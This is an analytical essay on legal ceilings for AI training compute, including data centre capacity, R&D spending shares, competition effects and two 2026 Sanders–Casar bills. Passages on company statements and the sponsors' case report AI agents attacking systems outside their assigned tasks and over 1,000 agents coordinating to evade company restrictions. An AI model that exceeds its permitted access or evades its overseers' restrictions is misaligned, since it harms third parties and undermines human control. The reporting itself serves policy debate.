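Scale-dependent methods make the overhang harder to measure. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, even a great leap in algorithms from automated research could have little effect until developers had the training compute to use it. Under a ceiling, the benefits would appear as soon as developers could train larger models, and a regulator who tested only legal models would underestimate the jump. But such methods are hard to discover without large experiments, so nobody can say whether this hidden part of the overhang would be large.

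Supporters of caps reply that cluster limits can prevent much of the build-up. If the largest legal cluster stays the same size, nobody has a bigger one ready when the ceiling rises. Developers would first need to find buildings and power, install fast connections and get the system working, which would give governments some warning.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a limit on each cluster doesn't stop manufacturers from making more chips. Owners could spread them over many small sites and link them later, and low-communication training would shorten the wait. MIRI's agreement allows large clusters inside monitored facilities, so some of the hardware would already be in place. To stop the stock from growing, governments would have to limit chip production or the total number of chips in use, which would also restrict harmless work that needs the same chips.

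Governments could also raise the ceiling in steps. Six increases in effective compute of about 2.7-fold each would release the 420-fold overhang, with time to test the new models between steps. With one step every six months, this would take three years and match the pace of progress in the example without a cap. Because methods would keep improving, each increase in the legal limit would have to be smaller than 2.7-fold to stay on that schedule.

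Gradual release depends on an authority that still controls the chips. If a treaty collapsed or a country left it, the owners of the largest clusters could start training immediately, and other countries might abandon the limits to keep up. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the stock of chips small while the cap is in force, but developers would still have the methods they have learned.

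## What a ceiling would mean for the frontier companies

The leading AI companies already use data centres that could reach any of the proposed ceilings in about a month or less. In November 2026 the largest by electrical power was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 824 MW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI estimates power partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

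Colossus 2 is still the largest by computing capacity, which matters more for a training ceiling. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, compared with 820,000 for New Carlisle a few days earlier. New Carlisle's chips apparently do less arithmetic per watt. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Each company also spreads its work over several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million.

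Much larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028 and New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW. SpaceXAI should finish Colossus 2 in 2027, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the completed site will have 1.8 million H100-equivalents of compute and cost $58 billion.

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second. The run would need about 6 gigawatts, more than twice the power of the largest site now planned, so a developer might have to spread it over several sites. The run would use 200 times as much compute as Aguirre's ceiling allows, and 200,000 times as much as MIRI's.

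Companies may not build that much, even if they can. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, because bigger projects need new data centres, then new power plants and chip factories. By that argument, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's internal forecast is that its capacity will rise from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to slow within a few years, once they use most of the world's AI chips and can expand only as fast as factories make new ones.

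### How quickly a large cluster reaches each ceiling

The largest AI data centre in February 2025, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size performs:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The site reaches 10^24 FLOP in 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. The table compares it with newer and planned sites, assuming a company devotes the whole site to one run. Companies often divide a site among many jobs.

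| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 145 days |
| Colossus 2, mid-2026 projection | 1.1 million | 38 minutes | 6 hours | 26 days |
| Colossus 2, complete | 1.8 million | 23 minutes | 4 hours | 16 days |
| Meta's Hyperion, planned for 2028 | 3.7 million | 11 minutes | 2 hours | 8 days |

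A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop every frontier company from training a new model at today's scale. Colossus 2 would finish the largest legal run in less than an hour. Companies would depend on their existing models and whatever further training of those models the law allowed.

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a company could train a new model with about half of GPT-4's compute. The model would be much more capable than GPT-4 because training methods have improved since 2023. But it would have a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute and a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP that Anthropic has reportedly used as an upper limit for most of its frontier models.

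A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs about twice the size of the largest published estimate. It's hard to say how soon this would restrict anyone. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, one would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025, but Anthropic's reported figures suggest that at least one leading company did not follow that trend. Colossus 2 at its projected capacity could perform almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so hardware is no longer the obstacle to exceeding the ceiling.

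### Which spending a ceiling touches

A ceiling restricts individual training runs, but the run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a frontier company's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024:

- about $0.5 billion, or 7%, on the final training runs of released models;
- about $4.5 billion, or two-thirds, on other research and development;
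- $1.8 billion, or about a quarter, on serving users.

Other research and development includes experiments, tests before a large run, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

The estimate is old and rough. The totals come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which include projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents list $1 billion of research compute as an expense spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion.

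The cost of the final runs is even less certain. Most of it comes from GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million for that model, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even at the high end, final runs would account for less than half of the company's research and development compute.

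Two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to check whether OpenAI was unusual. They compared each company's reported research spending with the cost of its final runs, which they estimated from the compute used to train the models it released.

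| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of the computation, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. For example, if OpenAI's final runs had achieved three times the utilisation of its other research, 9.6% of the spending would have paid for about 24% of the FLOP.

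There seems to be no newer estimate of the final-run share at a leading company, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. OpenAI's projected research spending rose to about $9 billion that year, while Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Final runs may therefore have become a smaller part of the total.

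Anthropic spends a larger share on research. The company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took at most 27%. By the outlet's estimate, at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and the rest went to free public access. This estimate doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

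A ceiling would directly ban only training runs above it, whether or not the company planned to release the result. A low ceiling would therefore block some of the spending that Epoch AI counts as other research, such as training a large unreleased model to generate data. It would also make some permitted experiments pointless, since a company has no reason to test a method at a tenth of full scale if the full run of 10^27 FLOP is banned. These indirect effects would be small with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could affect a large part of the research budget in this way.

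### Unused capacity under a ceiling and a cluster limit

OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Roughly half of that would go to research, enough for 11 runs at a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, 1,100 at 10^25 or 11,000 at 10^24. The true numbers would be lower because research uses chips less efficiently, but a ceiling on its own would still leave almost all of the company's hardware available for legal work.

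Some of that hardware could serve customers. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices for chip time had risen by about 30% during the year. In the short run, a ceiling might improve Anthropic's finances. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times the cost of serving paying customers, and research was the main source of its operating loss. If it moved chips from research to customers, it could sell more and spend less on developing the next model.

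The longer-term risk is that customers would stop spending more each year if models improved more slowly. Anthropic has signed compute contracts on the assumption that this spending will keep growing. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026.

Anthropic's total commitment is uncertain because the company removed the figure from its public filing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, MarketWatch estimated the total at up to $807 billion. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, of which Anthropic must pay about 80% even if it doesn't use the chips. Unless a law released it from those contracts, Anthropic would have to find enough customers or other permitted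 work to cover the payments. Some contracts would be easier to leave than others. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. SpaceXAI would then have to find another tenant.

*A Narrow Path* proposes limiting each cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. Colossus 2 would be more than a hundred times too large, and OpenAI would have to divide the chips it had at the end of 2025 among about 175 separate facilities. This would disrupt training more than serving users, because separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data constantly. Still, the owners would have spent tens of billions of dollars on buildings, power connections and fast networks that they could no longer use as planned.

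The limit would also affect companies that don't train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommender systems, image and video generators, open models and cloud customers' workloads, often in the same large data centres.

MIRI's agreement would be less costly for the owners, who could keep their largest sites as monitored facilities and run existing models there. A company like Anthropic could still have to find a new use for up to two-thirds of its compute because of the restrictions on training.

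### Effects on competition

No government has imposed a training ceiling, so its effects on competition are a matter of inference. The cost of the largest legal run gives a starting point. Denain and Wu convert compute into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If H100s run at 40% utilisation and cost $2 an hour each, a training run costs about $1.4 million at 10^24 FLOP, $14 million at 10^25 and $1.4 billion at 10^27. MiniMax's research budget of $141 million would pay for ten runs at 10^25 FLOP but only a tenth of a run at 10^27. A low ceiling would therefore let many companies train at the legal maximum, while only a handful of rich companies could afford to do so under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

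A low ceiling would also disrupt the leaders more than their followers. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, so a ceiling of 10^25 would have allowed both models but not OpenAI's GPT-4. More recent Chinese models may be larger, but their developers have less hardware to lose. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A site of that size would take about a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with 26 days for Colossus 2, so the highest ceiling would preserve much of the American advantage in hardware. That advantage would hardly matter at 10^25 FLOP, which the smaller site would reach in four days and Colossus 2 in six hours.

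The leaders would keep one large advantage if the law let them continue using their older models. Suppose the best existing model used 10^26 FLOP and the ceiling is 10^24. To match it, a newcomer's training would need to become 100 times as efficient, which takes about four years if efficiency triples annually and two years if it grows tenfold. Until then, only companies that already owned models above the ceiling could sell the best models, unless they released the weights or others distilled them. Miotti and Wasil's ban on using models above the ceiling would remove this advantage, while MIRI's agreement would leave it in place.

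Evidence on how quickly followers catch up is mixed, and it covers only three companies, too few to settle the question. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, although that figure is a lower bound.

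Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models or the services around them. Under a ceiling, every company would approach the same limit on scale, so companies would probably compete more on training methods, private data, prices and products. Companies with many customers would have an advantage in data and products, and Google and Meta could build models into services that billions of people already use.

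Large companies would keep an advantage in research too. A ceiling would not reduce the several billion dollars a year that OpenAI spends on experiments, and a company that can afford thousands of trial runs is more likely to find an efficient method. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between companies. If those differences persisted, the leaders might lose their advantage in scale but still have the best models. They would also have more reason to keep their methods secret, since a published improvement would help rivals train a better model under the same ceiling.

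### Company statements and pauses

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for part of August 2026 and restarted it on 28 August. The hold shows that a company can delay a major run when it has doubts about its safeguards. But the hold did not limit the compute for that run or any later one, and OpenAI decided when to resume.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and asked the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to oversee, and that OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems outside their assigned task. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce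 the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
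- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. A limit on the rate of progress could still restrict compute, depending on how fast methods improve:

permitted growth in training compute = permitted growth in effective compute ÷ growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose companies agreed that effective compute should grow no more than fivefold a year. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, the physical compute used in the largest run could still grow by two-thirds. If they became ten times as efficient, it would have to shrink by half. The agreement would then act as a falling ceiling on physical compute, although capability would continue to rise.

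Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is almost the opposite of a training ceiling, since companies would still build more powerful models and delay only their release. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited his company's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

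As reported, none of these September statements endorses a numerical ceiling on training compute, and all depend heavily on what other companies do. In the blog commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as a commitment to admit evaluators but not to slow down alone. He says Anthropic also presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan in the filing and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A legal ceiling would remove part of this competitive pressure, because rivals under the same law would have to stop at the same point. But it would also restrict the larger models that the company's contracts and plans may depend on.

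In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily towards them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five central elements, which Amodei presents as the minimum for an effective law. Amodei argues that the danger depends largely on how carefully developers train, test and control their models. If so, rules about those practices could make a large model safe enough to build, and a ceiling would stop careful companies as well as reckless ones. MIRI, by contrast, supports a ceiling because it thinks nobody yet knows what sufficient care would involve.

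## Caps in bills before the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced two bills in 2026 that would limit the computation available to AI developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would temporarily forbid training that uses more than 10^25 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. Congress has not passed either bill.

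### The superintelligence bill

Sanders introduced the first bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. If the definition left out integer operations, a developer could do part of the arithmetic in an integer format and exclude it from the count. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would run the scheme, and its secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

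Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one not yet on the market, until the department was fully staffed and had issued the safety rules the bill requires. The threshold would therefore act as a training ceiling, at the same level where the EU only requires companies to report and manage risks.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice the compute this limit allows, so during the pause nobody could legally train a new model on the scale OpenAI had reached by 2023.

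The rule on modification applies however little compute the change takes. Llama 3.1 405B used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and its weights are public, so anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded copy, even briefly, would break the law. People could still modify DeepSeek-V3, which used a third of the threshold. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which usually means changing the model, so it would need some way to permit such changes.

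Once the pause ended, developers could legally train larger models, such as one using 10^27 FLOP, if the department accepted their plans. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

The permanent ban applies to superintelligence and sets no numerical threshold. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The definition also covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

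This design combines a temporary ceiling on compute with a permanent ban based on capability, so legislators don't have to guess how much compute a superintelligence would need. But officials would have to predict from a developer's plan whether a training run might produce a forbidden system, and they can't do that reliably using scaling laws.

The definition has already changed once. In Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that some 2026 models already met it. That would be harder under the later wording, which requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains.

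The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to a 19 November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines these as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics, even if its developer used it only internally.

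The pause appears to leave released models in service, since it forbids deployment only for unreleased ones. But possessing a released model with a precursor trait would be illegal. Companies might therefore lose products under the trait rule that they could have kept under the compute rule.

Company decision-makers and individuals outside companies could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Standard reports that the prison term applies only to certain provisions, and that other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For companies, they propose a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution and loss of the charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces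 Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on politics. A cabinet department needs money from Congress and a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president who disliked the law could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules. But if the president and Congress fought over appointments or funding, the pause could last much longer than its supporters intended.

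### The data centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* names Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner on the proposal. The House version is H.R. 9442.

News reports often describe the moratorium as applying above 20 MW, but that is only half of one of two alternative tests. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site with a single owner or operator is an AI data centre if it meets either test:

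- It is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its size.
- Its maximum power exceeds 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack or has liquid cooling for its hardware.

The bill doesn't define "at scale", so a 5 MW site that trains language models might count. AI isn't part of the second test, so it would cover a large scientific computing centre with liquid cooling even if nobody there trained a model. Connected sites under common control count as one, so an owner couldn't avoid the 20 MW test by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

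From the day it became law, the bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade a data centre it covers. Amazon could keep running New Carlisle at its present size but would have to stop expanding it. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but it lists server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count.

A cluster limit of 10,000 H100s would force the owner of Colossus 2 to break up the site, but would let anyone build more small ones. A construction freeze would leave Colossus 2 intact and stop new sites of almost any useful size. The freeze would therefore keep the largest possible run from growing much further, but it would not ban any run that existing hardware can complete. It would also protect companies that already have large sites from newcomers.

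The next table applies both bills to some specific cases, assuming that none of the models has a precursor trait.

| Action | Superintelligence bill, during the pause | Data centre moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP at an existing site | illegal | legal |
| Train a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP at an existing site | legal | legal |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on a few chips | illegal | legal |
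| Keep serving a released model trained with 10^26 FLOP | legal | legal |
| Build a 100 MW site to serve released models | legal | illegal |

The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The government would have to review AI products before release to make sure they were safe and didn't threaten "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

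Most of these conditions are unrelated to dangerous models. Even if researchers learned to control advanced AI, the freeze would continue until Congress had also settled electricity prices and labour standards, so it is poorly targeted as a compute cap. However, supporters who care equally about jobs and the environment want it to cover those issues too.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would have to include energy and water use, noise and wages, but not the number of chips or the size of training runs. The inspections could help build the hardware register that a limit on cluster size needs, but only if the department decided to collect more information than the bill requires.

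### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar base their case for the superintelligence bill mainly on recent failures of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems. In the OpenAI case, more than 1,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also point out that people have used AI to create new viruses, and they fear this could lead to new biological weapons.

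Most of these incidents happened while companies were testing models, so they are more direct evidence for stricter rules on testing than for a limit on training. The sponsors go further and argue that companies unable to control their present models should not build stronger ones. In Sanders's words, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

They also argue that the bill would hold companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. OpenAI has since paused some of its training, but under conditions it set itself. Casar told reporters that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

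Several employees of the leading companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team. He said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. Both men share the sponsors' fear of superintelligence, but neither defends a ceiling of 10^25 in the quoted remarks.

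### Lost benefits and vague definitions

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, calls a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). He expects more capable systems to speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

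Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Many specialised medical models could still be trained, because they use far fewer operations than the threshold of 10^25. But researchers also use the largest general models, and they would have to wait for better ones. How much they would lose depends on the length of the pause, which the bill doesn't set.

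Del Schlangen makes the most specific criticism in Reason, arguing that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have. The sponsors said in September that models could "automate research to build smarter AI" and could get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. Schlangen accepts that it is debatable whether the speed-up METR found at Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but he points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

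Some of this breadth is deliberate. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as AI replacing humans in developing new AI, so he may not consider its effect on current models a mistake. But the vague wording is a problem even for people who share his aim. Almost any software that writes code automates part of AI research, and ordinary improvements in reasoning might count as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations, but can't be sure whether the finished model will deceive people.

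The penalties make this uncertainty more serious. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they knowingly ignore a substantial risk, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that an executive intended to break the law. Executives who approved a training run knowing that it might produce a forbidden trait could face prison. Legislators could reduce the problem by defining each trait through a published test and letting developers remove the trait before penalties applied.

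Some groups that worry about superintelligence also withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking the risk seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an existing, milder bill that would set a threshold of 10^26 operations and have the Department of Energy test models above it, without banning them.

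### China and a ban by one country

President Trump objects mainly that restrictions would help China. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and that the United States was well ahead and would stay there. In the same speech, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, so the bill would reverse his policy.

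Casar answers that winning the race would itself be disastrous. At a Politico event covered in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he compared the two countries to a car heading for a cliff and said that "if you win the race, you fall off the edge of the cliff." Trump's argument depends on the assumption that the winner could control a superintelligence, in which case a country that gave up the race would give its rival an enormous advantage. Casar's depends on the assumption that nobody could control it, so being first would bring no benefit, and an American ban would at least remove some of the developers likely to cause the disaster.

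Even on Casar's assumption, stopping only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. He replies that a pause at home would show China that the United States was serious about an "enforceable and verifiable" treaty. He also says Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so slowing frontier development in the United States would slow China too.

The second reply has some support, because distillation from a stronger model makes catching up easier. But it holds only until Chinese developers reach the paused frontier, which Scher and colleagues thought would take about six months. After that, they could keep improving without a stronger American model to distill. A domestic pause would probably do little about Chinese competition unless it quickly led to an agreement.

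The superintelligence bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere. The new department would work with the State Department on this. Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill can only direct the government to negotiate, and the American pause would begin whether or not China agreed to one. Casar acknowledges that this is why some critics, including people in the industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement.

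Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, took a position between the two sides on 3 September. He accepted a pause but rejected a permanent ban by the United States alone. A pause is easier to defend against the China objection because Congress can watch what China does and let American companies resume. However, a permanent ban on superintelligence alone might hold American companies back little for years, if the department applied it narrowly.

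The data centre bill has stricter export rules. It would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country whose laws do not match the American conditions on safety, jobs and the environment. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first. The ban would make it harder for companies to move their projects abroad, but it would also cut off allies and give buyers a strong reason to turn to Chinese chips.

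That bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Amodei as open to slowing down, but only if other countries do the same. Sanders included the quotations to show support for a pause, but they are much better support for an international agreement than for the bill's freeze, which would start before any other country had acted.

### After the midterm elections

The Associated Press reported in September, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. From January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

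Sanders and Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if their side won. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of its original sponsors, has called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the Democratic agenda "on day 1". But Democrats are divided on AI, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump can also veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. A federal cap on training compute before 2029 therefore seems unlikely unless Trump changes his mind or another serious incident persuades his party to support one.

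In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has a similar plan. As Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place. It would also create criminal penalties.

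A ban on self-improvement would not replace a compute cap, because companies could still train ever larger models as long as people did the research. The ban would target the use of AI for research, the source of faster algorithmic progress, which a cap would still allow if each training run stayed small. However, the ban would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to decide how much of a company's research its AI systems had done, and even METR could not measure AI's contribution at Anthropic precisely.

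When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing superintelligence bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrow bill would need a definition that distinguishes an AI system building its successor from an engineer using AI to write code. That distinction is getting harder to draw as companies hand more of the work to AI.
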